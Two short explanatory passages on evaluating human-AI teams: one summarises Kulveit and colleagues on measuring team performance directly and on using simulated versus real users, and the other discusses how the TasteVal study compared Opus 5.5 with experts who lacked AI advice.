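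A team of people and AI isn't always better than its members. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together judged medical evidence more accurately than either did alone, but also research showing that an AI teammate often makes coordination, communication and trust worse. Testers can't infer a team's performance from its members' separate scores, so they have to measure it directly. Because tests with people are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated users for early versions and real participants for systems close to release. They warn that current simulations probably don't capture people's biases and tiredness well.

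TasteVal's experts had an AI agent write their code, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The study therefore doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who could ask Opus 5.5 for advice. That expert could always copy the model's suggestions, so if the expert and the model together did worse than the model alone, the expert must have rejected good advice or wasted resources. Comparing a system with people who use the same system therefore shows whether people still add anything to its work. Comparing it with people who use last year's system would show whether the new system, working alone, is better than what those people can already do.
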